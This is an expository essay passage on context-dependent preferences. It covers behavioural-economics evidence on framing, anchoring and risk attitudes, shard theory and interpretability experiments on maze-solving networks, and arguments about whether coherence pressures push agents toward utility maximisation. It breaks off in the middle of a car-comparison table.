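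It is uncertain how much an arbitrary number changes the prices people give. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the social security experiment in 2012 with common consumer goods and found only very weak effects, and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect than the original. Klein and colleagues found large effects in all 36 of their samples, but their participants were estimating facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, and an irrelevant number can distort an estimate without changing what anyone wants. The finding that people keep their prices in order within a session is therefore more secure than the finding that the starting number can double or triple those prices.

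### Risk attitudes in insurance and savings

Laboratory tasks are brief and unfamiliar, so economists have also studied insurance, where people commit their own money for a year or more. *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) examined 702 American households that had each chosen separate deductibles (the part of each claim that the customer pays) for collisions, other damage to their car, and their home. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim this year and pays an extra $30 to lower its deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible saves it $12.50 on average, so paying $30 suggests that it strongly dislikes risk. Declining to pay still more for a $100 deductible puts an upper limit on that dislike. Each choice therefore gives a range for the household's risk aversion, and if its attitude to risk is the same everywhere,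 the three ranges should overlap.

For most households, the ranges of risk aversion implied by their home and car insurance choices did not overlap, and the data rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. The test assumes that households maximise expected utility and know their own chances of making a claim, and the result depends heavily on the first assumption. In a later study of deductible choices, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) showed that most households' choices fit a single set of preferences if the model lets households overweight small probabilities. Some of the apparent inconsistency between contexts may therefore arise because households depart from expected utility in a consistent way.

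*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) gives more support to the idea that people's attitudes to risk are consistent across settings. It studied nearly 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose their levels of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance and decided how to invest their pension savings. Employees who took more cover than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others, and their choices in the other kinds predicted their cover better than detailed demographic information did. The link between insurance and investment choices was much weaker, though stronger among the financially sophisticated. Einav and colleagues estimated that up to 30% of employees might have made choices consistent with one attitude to risk in all six decisions.

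The two studies differ mainly in how they define stability. Barseghyan and colleagues asked whether a household has the same level of risk aversion in each context, while Einav and colleagues asked whether people keep the same rank relative to others. If every household were twice as risk-averse about its home as about its car, the first test would reject stability and the second would find a perfect correlation. A person can therefore be consistently more cautious than their neighbours without being equally cautious in every context.

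Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found a similar mixture of consistency and inconsistency when they gave 1,507 participants 39 measures of risk-taking. People's descriptions of their own attitudes to risk agreed fairly well with one another and changed little over six months, but their behaviour in laboratory gambles varied from one task to the next.

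### Learning values one context at a time

Some of these inconsistencies may come from how people learn what things are worth. *Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021) tested this with 800 people in eight versions of a learning task. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols and saw how many points they won. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In each pair, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%.

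A standard model of such learning keeps a running value Q for each symbol and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If r is the number of points, Q settles near the symbol's average payout. Bavard and colleagues proposed that people instead learn from a rescaled reward, which depends on the smallest and largest rewards R that they have met in that context:

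r = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

After enough trials, the symbols would have these values:

| Symbol | Average points | Value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rescaling is useful when people choose between the two symbols in a pair. It makes a difference of half a point as easy to notice as a difference of five, so people can learn well even when the stakes are small. But it can lead to worse choices between symbols from different pairs. In the last part of the experiment, participants chose between the worse 10-point symbol and the better 1-point symbol. They usually picked the second, as the rescaled values predict, even though the first is worth more than three times as much on average.

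Bavard and colleagues found that better learning within each context made this mistake more common. When they made learning easier, for example by also showing what the rejected symbol would have paid, participants rescaled more strongly and made more errors with the new pairs. In an earlier experiment with 60 people, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) similarly found that rescaling emerged gradually during learning and was stronger in participants who understood how the task was divided into contexts. The rescaling was incomplete, because the model that fitted best mixed absolute and relative values.

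Animals show a similar effect. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven food pellets, then let them choose between a guaranteed four and an even chance of two or six. The birds that expected seven, for which four was fewer than expected, were more inclined to gamble than the birds that expected one. A reference point can evidently come from experience, without words.

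### When the frame is evidence

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie dispute the assumption that frames carry no information. Outside the laboratory, a speaker is more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before, and to give a treatment's survival rate if that rate is better than usual. A listener who hears "80% survive" rather than "20% die" can reasonably infer that the treatment compares well with others and rate it more highly. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. On their view, a person whose preferences look inconsistent may have the same values under both frames but different beliefs about the options.

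Sher and McKenzie tested the idea in *Options as Information* (2014) with two candidates for a programming job. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in a language the participants didn't know, while the other had written 70. People who saw both candidates offered the second a higher salary, but people who saw only one candidate offered more to the first. Sher and McKenzie asked these participants how many programs a typical candidate would have written, and the answers depended heavily on which candidates they had seen. They then gave those answers as background facts to new participants, each of whom assessed a single candidate. The new participants' salary offers reproduced the original reversal. The difference in beliefs was therefore enough to produce it, with no difference in values.

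Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) found the same result for a basketball player described by shots made or shots missed. Leakage also helps explain why people tend to accept defaults. Those who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default, so the default works as a recommendation. In all these cases, people lack some relevant fact and the context helps supply it.

The disease problem is a borderline case. As Kühberger notes, "200 people will be saved" may suggest that this is more than anyone expected. The sentence also leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and in several experiments the effect disappeared when researchers spelled it out. David Mandel has suggested that people hear "200" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in one version than in the other. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording in *Exactly*, a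 post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived. That counts against Mandel's explanation but not against every form of leakage, because even an exact number can reveal the speaker's attitude. Kühberger thinks that several processes contribute, including emotional reactions to a certain gain or loss and a tendency to reduce the numbers to "some" and "none".

Leakage explains much less about the other findings. Lichtenstein and Slovic stated the odds and prizes of every bet, so the students learned nothing new about what they could win from being asked for a price. The business students in the study by Ariely and colleagues knew that the opening price came from their own social security number, which has no bearing on the value of a keyboard. Participants in the learning experiments had seen how many points each symbol gave. Insurance is an intermediate case. A household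 may choose a low deductible for its home because it believes burglary is more common than the claims data show, and its attitude to risk could be the same as for its car.

### How far people keep their goals

The evidence that people have lasting goals is stronger than a list of biases suggests. Participants in these experiments wanted more lives saved, more money and less noise in every context. The context changed how much risk they would accept, or how much of one good they would give up for another. Einav and colleagues found that the same people made the more cautious choices across several kinds of insurance. Many of the most famous reversals also involve options that are nearly equal in value. Both disease programmes save 200 people on average, and the two bets in the example differ by about a cent in average payoff. A person with firm goals could choose between such options based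 on their wording and lose very little.

Near-ties do not explain all of these effects. Kühberger describes a large study by DeKay and colleagues that varied the disease problem in many ways, including by making one option better on average, and the framing effect appeared in almost all of the variations. In the learning experiment, participants mostly chose an option that averaged 0.75 points over one that averaged 2.5. Households in the insurance study faced real premiums, and their attitudes to risk still seemed to differ between car and home insurance.

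People can sometimes make their standards consistent when they see two contexts together or get repeated feedback. Rachev and colleagues found that respondents who already knew the disease problem were less affected by its wording. Repeated auctions made preference reversals less common. Tversky and Kahneman's students often chose an inferior pair of gambles when they judged each gamble separately, but never when they saw the totals. These corrections show that people care about consistency once they notice a conflict, but not that a single standard guided their earlier choices, because they could just as well have formed one when they noticed the conflict.

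## Shard theory's account of values tied to context

In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed that learning from rewards ties people's standards to particular contexts. Their account, shard theory, describes a person's values as a large collection of shards. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened it. Pope and Turner wrote mainly about humans, but they also hoped to explain how AI systems come to value things, since many of these systems learn from rewards too.

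### From a sip of juice to a search for it

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The baby has a simple inborn circuit that responds to sugar. When juice reaches the baby's tongue, the circuit produces a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the computations that had just led to the reward, a step called credit assignment. If the baby had just seen a juice pouch and reached for it, the baby will be more likely to reach the next time it sees one. This learned tendency is the beginning of a juice shard. It has little effect in the bath, where nothing resembles the situations in which the baby got juice.

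The same process can produce values less tied to the body. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and a friendship shard starts to form.

Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel. This gives the baby a world model, an internal picture of objects and how they behave. Once the model includes things that are out of sight, the thought of a pouch in the next room can lead the baby to crawl there and drink the juice, and the reward strengthens that thought. The shard now responds to juice as the world model represents it, not just to the sight of a pouch. Pope and Turner conclude that the child comes to want juice rather than the reward signal that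 taught it to want juice. They expect the same of AI systems, so they think it is usually a mistake to assume that a system trained with rewards will try to maximise reward.

### Bids for plans

As the child learns to plan, several shards may be active at once and favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe each shard as bidding for plans, though a simple shard does no planning of its own. When the juice shard is active, it pushes the child's thinking in directions that have led to juice before. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the child to settle on a plan that ended in juice, credit assignment will make that memory come up more readily. It will not do the same for a trick the child has never tried, even if that trick would work just as well.

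An expected-utility maximiser would give every plan a score on one scale and choose the highest. A simple model of bidding multiplies each shard's bid for a plan by how active the shard is in the current context, and adds up the results:

score(plan, context) = a₁(context) × b₁(plan) + a₂(context) × b₂(plan) + …

Suppose a child's juice shard bids 4 for fetching a pouch and a company shard bids 3 for playing with Dad, with each bid weighted by how active its shard is. In the kitchen, the juice shard is fully active and the company shard is half active, so juice wins by 4 to 1.5. In the playroom, the company shard is fully active and the juice shard's activity is only 0.2, so playing wins by 3 to 0.8. The child's choices are orderly within each room but reverse between rooms, even though the unweighted bids stay the same.

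If each shard's activity were the same in every room, the formula would give each plan a single score, and the child would have one evaluator. A utility function can include both juice and company, so shard theory differs from utility maximisation in the way context switches values on and off. The formula is only an illustration, because Pope and Turner do not specify how bids combine. Shards may also affect which plans come to mind, so the child in the playroom might never think of juice.

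### Biases as by-products of learning

Pope and Turner conjecture that many human biases arise in this way. People with similar reward circuits who learn similar lessons would develop similar shards, and different circumstances would activate different shards, so people would be predictably inconsistent. The experiments in which learners rescaled rewards to fit each context show one way reinforcement can produce such inconsistencies. But the conjecture is too general to explain particular biases. For example, it does not predict which option people will favor under each wording of the disease problem.

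One reader of Pope and Turner's essay compared it to the theory of constructed preferences in psychology and behavioural economics, which holds that people often have no stored ranking and work out a preference only when they have to choose. The economist Douglas Bernheim, whose work with Rangel treats conflicting choices as unranked, holds a view of this kind. He thinks that people combine the many aspects of their experience only when a decision requires it, and that the weight they give each aspect may depend on the context. He wants to identify the contexts in which people understand their options well, so that economists can use the choices made there to learn what is good for those people. Shard theory is meant to predict which influences a history of rewards will create, so if it is right, it could explain where the weights come from.

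### Whether a fixed utility function is unnatural

DragonGod draws a stronger conclusion from shard theory in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions come close to maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The restriction to states rules out functions like Shah's for the twitching creature. DragonGod suspects that strong coherence is "anti-natural", meaning that the processes that produce intelligent systems in our universe do not tend to produce strongly coherent ones, but calls this idea low-confidence speculation.

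The main argument is based on how animals evolved. Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism pass on its genes. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals do this, but mammals value safety, play and company for their own sake rather than as means to reproduction. DragonGod infers that selection and training both produce systems that carry out the kinds of thinking that correlated with past success, rather than systems that maximise a fixed function.

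The argument gives good reason to doubt that a system will adopt the objective its training selected for, but much less reason to doubt that it has a single utility function. An animal that traded off safety, play and company at the same rates in every context would maximise one function, though not reproductive success. To show that animals lack a fixed function, DragonGod needs evidence that these rates change with context. The experiments on framing and learned values provide some, although in many of them people kept the same broad goals.

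Several people who replied to DragonGod thought the argument addressed the wrong question, because even if evolution and deep learning do not produce utility maximisers directly, the systems they produce might build one. One commenter proposed putting any capable mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. This would be inefficient at first, but a determined designer could improve it. Another thought that humans fall short of strong coherence because evolution produced a species that could build computers before it produced a perfectly coherent one. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already pursue a single objective, though only in a narrow domain.

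DragonGod replied that people do not know how to design a capable general intelligence piece by piece, and can only find one through search processes such as training. If so, wanting a maximiser would not be enough to get one. DragonGod also asked whether the critics would take a pill that turned them into expected-utility maximisers with a single simple goal. Anyone who refuses has a reason, given their present values, not to become such a maximiser. But they could still build a separate machine that maximises something, so the objection about what people or AI systems might build still stands.

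A more sympathetic reply is that values do take the form of shards and that capable agents will pursue goals. On this view, an agent's shards gradually stop interfering with each other, but the agent does not become a maximiser in every context, because that would mean overriding much of what it already cares about. Turner has similarly suggested that a utility function is a measuring stick. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds may use one to avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of both, without applying the same function in every context. Whether shards would stay separate under pressure or merge into one maximiser depends on how agents settle conflicts among their values.

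### A test in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for shards in a small neural network that solves mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When Mini and colleagues placed the cheese elsewhere, the network still went to it in some mazes. In others it went to the top-right corner instead, and in a few it reached neither.

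To test whether the choice was random, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. They predicted the outcome from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen networks that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese in larger or smaller blocks.

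Cheese attracted the network more when it was near the top-right corner, where rewards had occurred during training. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), in an earlier post of the same title, describe one maze in which the network made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. This fits the idea that shards are most active in situations like those that formed them. But a network may also respond less reliably to cheese where it has never seen any.

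The network was also more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it from the fork was short, even after allowing for the number of steps. Only the number of steps affects how long the reward takes to arrive, and cheese just across a wall may be many steps away. Visual closeness therefore worked much like a frame. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, on the basis of shard theory, so it counts as a real prediction. The evidence is not entirely firm, because the effect disappeared in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs.

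Mini and colleagues also examined the network about halfway through its calculations, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of the channels, high activations appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place.

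They then tried to steer the network by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, as if cheese were there. This worked best for places near the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track where it is.

In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the network ran made it mostly ignore the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate.

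The edits to the network are weaker evidence than its choices that it lacks a single objective. One commenter asked why the researchers described the cheese channels as part of the network's motivation, when the channels might only record where the cheese is. An agent that wanted nothing but cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone gave it a false belief about the cheese's location. Turner answered that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like these, and that he counts a circuit that draws the network towards the cheese as a motivation. That may be true, but the edits are still compatible with either account.

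The training rewards provide better evidence against a single objective. Going to the corner was a poor way to earn them, because the cheese could be anywhere in the block. A network that had learned one reward-maximising goal would have gone for the cheese. This network had learned several tendencies, and Turner and colleagues found that even "cheese" and "corner" did not cover them all. However, the network was small and its task narrow, and training on more varied tasks may favour broader motives.

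### Looking for goals in later networks

Later work suggests that different goals need not occupy different parts of a network. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined a network trained on a maze game in which the player must collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks, the order no longer mattered, but the network still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. A habit that had been useful in training persisted when it was no longer needed, much as one would expect from shard theory.

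Inside the network, however, the researchers found that the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, at different levels. Adding one fixed number to every activation in a layer made the network go for the green key first 94% of the time. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the network had not yet visited, and they rose towards zero as it collected each key. When the researchers set the activations for some regions to zero, the network stayed out of those regions in every test, although nothing blocked its way.

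If shards exist in a network like this, they are patterns of activity in shared machinery rather than separate components, which makes them harder to find and count. The result comes mostly from one stage in the training of one small network, and some of the edits pushed its activations well outside their normal range. The cheese vector also helped inspire a method for steering language models by adding vectors to their activations. The method's success shows that researchers can shift a model's behaviour, but not that the model's values are tied to context.

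### Doubts about the theory

Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. This makes the theory hard to disprove, since one can always invent a shard to explain a surprising choice. Supporters reply that attributing an action to a shard implies that similar behaviour brought rewards in similar situations in the past. Researchers can check this against the training record of an artificial network, but nobody has a complete record for a person, so the theory is much easier to test on machines.

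Critics also say the plausible parts of the theory are not new. Neuroscientists already describe the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, as a set of regions that each bid for a behaviour such as fleeing or mating, while a central structure lets the strongest bid through. Machine learning researchers often think of neural networks as bundles of rules of thumb. Shard theory's most distinctive claims are more ambitious. Its supporters think researchers will be able to predict an agent's values from its history of rewards, and eventually design training that reliably produces the values they want. The maze study is a modest step towards such predictions. It anticipated some influences on one network's choices, but did not predict the full set of goals the network would learn.

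The theory also gives an incomplete picture of human learning. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds that it fits well with research on conditioning, in which animals and people come to respond to things that have accompanied rewards. In one experiment, people searched for coloured circles, and colours that had earned them money kept catching their attention. But people also acquire values by imitation and from what others tell them, often without any reward of their own. They can also overrule a learned response by thinking about it, as when someone on a diet starts to reach for juice and then chooses water. Such conscious control can make a person more consistent across contexts than separate learned responses would, though it often fails, as the difficulty of dieting shows.

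Another objection comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. They argue that genes cannot directly specify a fear of death, for example, because the concept of death is learned and has no fixed location in the brain. Yet twin studies find that genes account for part of the variation in nearly every reliably measurable human trait. Tinca Polderman and colleagues, who pooled studies of 17,804 traits in 2015, put the average share at 49%. For political values, the share is about 40%. Growing up in the same home usually explains much less of the variation, which is a difficulty for a theory that traces values to experience.

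Those figures describe differences within a population, so they do not mean that genes directly specify 40% of anyone's politics. Turner has pointed out that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution can hardly have wired in algebra. Genes may instead affect how the brain learns or how strongly it responds to particular rewards. A baby with an unusually strong taste for sugar would tend to develop a stronger juice shard, and its liking for juice would be partly heritable even though it was learned. The twin studies are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that upbringing alone forms values than against the idea that rewards tie values to contexts. Whether a value is inherited also does not determine how widely it applies, since an inherited fear may arise only in the dark and a learned principle may apply everywhere.

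## What inconsistency between contexts costs an agent

Even if rewards tie an agent's values to particular contexts, the agent may have a reason to make those values consistent. When its exchange rates differ between contexts, it can lose things it wants in all of them. What it loses may go to another party or be wasted.

### A cherry a round

The fruit trader can lose fruit to anyone who knows her rates. She gives a partner four cherries for two bananas at the harbour, the bananas for an apple at the market, and the apple for three cherries at the school. She finds each trade acceptable but ends up with one cherry fewer, and she will lose another each time they repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable individually but that is certain to leave it worse off.

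At exactly these rates the trader is indifferent to each swap, so she might decline. But her rates are mismatched enough that the partner can offer her slightly more than she requires on every swap and still gain overall. If she starts with 40 cherries, the partner can offer 21 bananas for them, when she requires only 20. The partner then offers 11 apples for the 21 bananas, when she requires only 10.5, and 34 cherries for the 11 apples, when she requires only 33. She prefers each trade to keeping what she has, but she ends up with six fewer cherries than she started with.

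### Losses that nobody gains from

The bookkeeper can lose money even if no one sets out to exploit her. Suppose she agrees at the office to work an hour on Saturday for 20 pounds, the least she will accept there. That evening at home, she hires a gardener for 60 pounds, the most she will pay there, to save herself an hour's work. She ends up with as much free time as before and 40 pounds less.

She can also lose by refusing offers. At the office she turns down an hour's help for 30 pounds, because an hour is worth only 20 to her there. At home she turns down an hour's work for 50 pounds, because an hour is worth 60 to her there. If she had accepted both, she would have had the same free time and 20 pounds more. No one made that 20 pounds by exploiting her two rates.

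Both kinds of loss disappear if she uses a single rate of r pounds an hour in both rooms. Every hour she sells then brings in at least r, and every hour she buys costs at most r, so a sale and a purchase together can never lose money. The sales she refuses would have brought in no more than r and the purchases she refuses would have cost at least r, so she has missed no profitable pair either. Nor could she gain by swapping an offer she took for one she refused. If her rates differ, on the other hand, any two different prices between them can produce a loss. An agent that wants to waste nothing, whatever offers it receives, must therefore satisfy

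r_c = r_d

for every two contexts c and d in which it can trade the same two goods. With three or more goods, the rates must also agree around loops like the fruit trader's, which is the joining condition for a single utility function again.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) applies this rule to human life, which many people refuse to price. In his example, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. When psychologists described the transplant dilemma to people in 2000, most were angry with Robert for even considering the cost. But if he pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one person when he could have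 saved 30 for the same money. To avoid every loss of this kind, he must make choices that fit a single price per life. He might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more.

Robert need not have a price in mind. If none of his options costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, any price in that range describes his choices equally well. He may also have to pass up an excellent project because it costs more than his whole budget. He also need not value all lives equally. Yudkowsky allows that Robert might value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. But Robert must then apply that ratio throughout the hospital, or he could have saved more people of one age without losing any of the other.

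### Two gambles considered separately

An agent's price for avoiding risk can also differ between contexts. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the resulting loss with two decisions that people faced at the same time. In the first, they chose between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, they chose between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. With these large imaginary sums, 73% of participants chose A and D. With small real stakes, 60% did. The totals show what is wrong with that combination:

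| Combination | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C together leave a person exactly $10 better off than A and D, whatever happens, because D is the same gamble as B with every outcome $1,000 lower. Someone who picks A and D gives up $10 of average winnings to avoid the gamble in the first choice, then accepts the same gamble in the second without improving their average outcome. Prospect theory predicts this mixture of caution about gains and risk-taking over losses.

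The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that the problem is much more general. They call a person a narrow bracketer if she applies her preferences to each decision separately. Suppose such a person would give up to 30 pounds of a gamble's average payoff to avoid its risk, but only up to 10 pounds if every outcome were 1,000 pounds higher. If she is offered the first gamble or a sure sum 29 pounds below its average, she takes the sure sum. If she is offered the higher-paying gamble or a sure sum 11 pounds below its average, she takes the gamble. The opposite choices would have left her with the same risk and 18 pounds more.

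The same construction works whenever adding a fixed sum to all of a gamble's outcomes changes what the person would pay to avoid the risk. According to the theorem, every narrow bracketer will therefore choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, unrelated decisions, unless she has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that adding a fixed sum never changes what she would pay. Among expected-utility maximisers, only those whose utility function is a straight line or has the form α − β·exp(−rx) meet this condition. Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that people outside this family can still choose a dominated combination even if they give almost all the weight to their total winnings and only a little to each decision by itself.

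The person in the theorem has one set of preferences about gains and losses, but she wastes money because she applies it to one decision at a time. An agent could therefore use the same utility function in every context and still waste money, unless it considers the combined effect of its decisions.

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested how often people make this mistake, using 190 participants, mostly students, at University College London. They divided the sums by 100 and paid in pounds, so that choosing A and D together cost 10 pence. Of the 53 people who played for real money, 28% chose A and D. Another 45 people saw the four combinations with the totals worked out, and none of them chose A and D. In a further group, which considered the original large sums without real payment, 54% chose A and D.

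In a survey of the American public, also with imaginary money, 66% chose A and D and only 3% chose B and C. Showing people the totals reduced the share choosing A and D to 6%. But in another of the survey's examples, 29% still chose the dominated combination after seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this. They estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions in the survey narrowly. That estimate assumes everyone has the same utility function, so it is less certain than the drop in mistakes when people saw the totals. More educated people did no better than others.

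### Whether losses push agents towards consistency

Grace argues that such losses push agents towards coherence. They give the agent and its makers a reason to remove inconsistency, and they may also let more consistent rivals outcompete the agent. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop an entirely new desire. Grace therefore expects an agent that becomes more coherent to want much the same things and pursue them with less waste. The strength of this push is unknown, and Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

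When an agent is consistent within each context, the pressure to be consistent across contexts depends on whether goods can move between them. If the bookkeeper's office paid her in canteen vouchers that nobody else would accept, her two rates would concern different goods and could not conflict. The pressure also depends on the offers she receives. If Saturday work always pays 15 pounds an hour and help always costs 70, she refuses both, just as someone with a single rate of 40 pounds would. The pressure should therefore be strongest on goods such as money and time, which an agent can use almost anywhere. Grace likewise suspects that competition favours consistency about the resources an agent needs to survive.

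An agent that cares about the context itself may feel no pressure to change. Grace accepts that this is true of the agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays, but points out that its makers may still want to change it. If its owner refuses to buy a red ball for $13 and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted $2.

Someone also has to notice the loss. Rabin and Weizsäcker's students were told to read both decisions before answering, and more than a quarter still chose the dominated pair. In ordinary life, usually nobody adds up the results of separate decisions. The bookkeeper's bank statement shows a receipt of 20 pounds and a payment of 60, and each seemed reasonable when she agreed to it. A developer who can compare an AI system's decisions across thousands of tasks is better placed to spot the pattern.

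Even a loss that the agent notices may not be worth preventing. If the bookkeeper makes her pair of bad trades twice a year, she loses 80 pounds a year. Working out what an hour is worth to her in every situation could easily take up time worth more than that. She could instead adopt one rate for paid work on Saturdays and leave everything else alone. An agent responding to losses in this way would tend to fix individual inconsistencies where the losses are large and frequent, and it could stop long before it had a global objective.

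### Avoiding losses without a utility function

Many writers on AI safety have made a stronger claim than Grace's, that mathematical theorems prove any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to make dominated choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book arguments are about bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

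Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are informal and points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. That theorem rules out dominated policies for choosing under uncertainty, but as Thornley notes, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the crucial assumption in Thornley's argument. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an extra dollar would break a tie between two equally good options. Someone with this gap could lose the dollar in a money pump by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, but nothing compels the second swap. They can adopt a policy of never choosing something they like less than an option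 they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy prevents every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan backwards from the last one.

The bookkeeper could use the policy too. Having sold an hour for 20 pounds, she would refuse to buy one for 60, because the two trades together would leave her worse off than making neither. She would not have to decide what an hour is worth between those two figures, but she would have to treat the whole range as a gap. If she really prefers a free hour to 50 pounds whenever she is in the kitchen, the policy will sometimes require her to act against that preference.

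Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending the axioms with money-pump arguments, objected to the policy in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. Once the person holds the album, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees no reason for it to affect the next choice. Thornley replied that this may matter to a theory of rationality, but the question here is what advanced AI systems will do. Thornley's reply seems right for the purpose of prediction, because a system that follows the policy avoids the losses whether or not philosophers approve of its reasons.

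A more practical difficulty is that the agent needs to know which trades it will be offered. An agent that has turned down two options may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them, and the policy then forbids both. An agent with one complete ranking can take the better of the two. Thornley answers that such losses may reflect the agent's ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences. That is true, but an agent that often meets unexpected offers would still find a complete ranking easier to use.

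### When consistency is not worth its price

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will become immune to exploitation, even if developers work hard to make them capable. Inconsistent preferences do no harm if nobody knows about them or can exploit them. Consistent preferences don't protect an agent against threats, fraud or a trader with better information. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet their companies survive in competitive markets.

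Bales also thinks immunity to exploitation has drawbacks. The effort that goes into making a system consistent could instead make it better at something else, and maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes too much computation to be possible. An AI system with circular preferences might not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C would pay to swap C for A, and the original system would see that as paying for something worse. Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that AI systems will come closer to consistency than they otherwise would, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

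The point about exploiters does not affect losses like Robert's, because he fails to save people without anyone taking advantage of him. Yudkowsky similarly observes that circular preferences waste time even if no one profits from them. The point about computation is harder to answer. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but suggests that a very capable system's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for humans to detect, in which case people might do best to predict its behaviour as if it were coherent. This reasoning would not apply to a system whose exchange rates visibly change with the wording of a request.

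The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024) that agents with limited time and attention often make better decisions by accepting some incoherence. In one of Thorstad's examples, a buyer compares cars two at a time, choosing the safer car if the prices are within $1,000 of each other and the cheaper car otherwise.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
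| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

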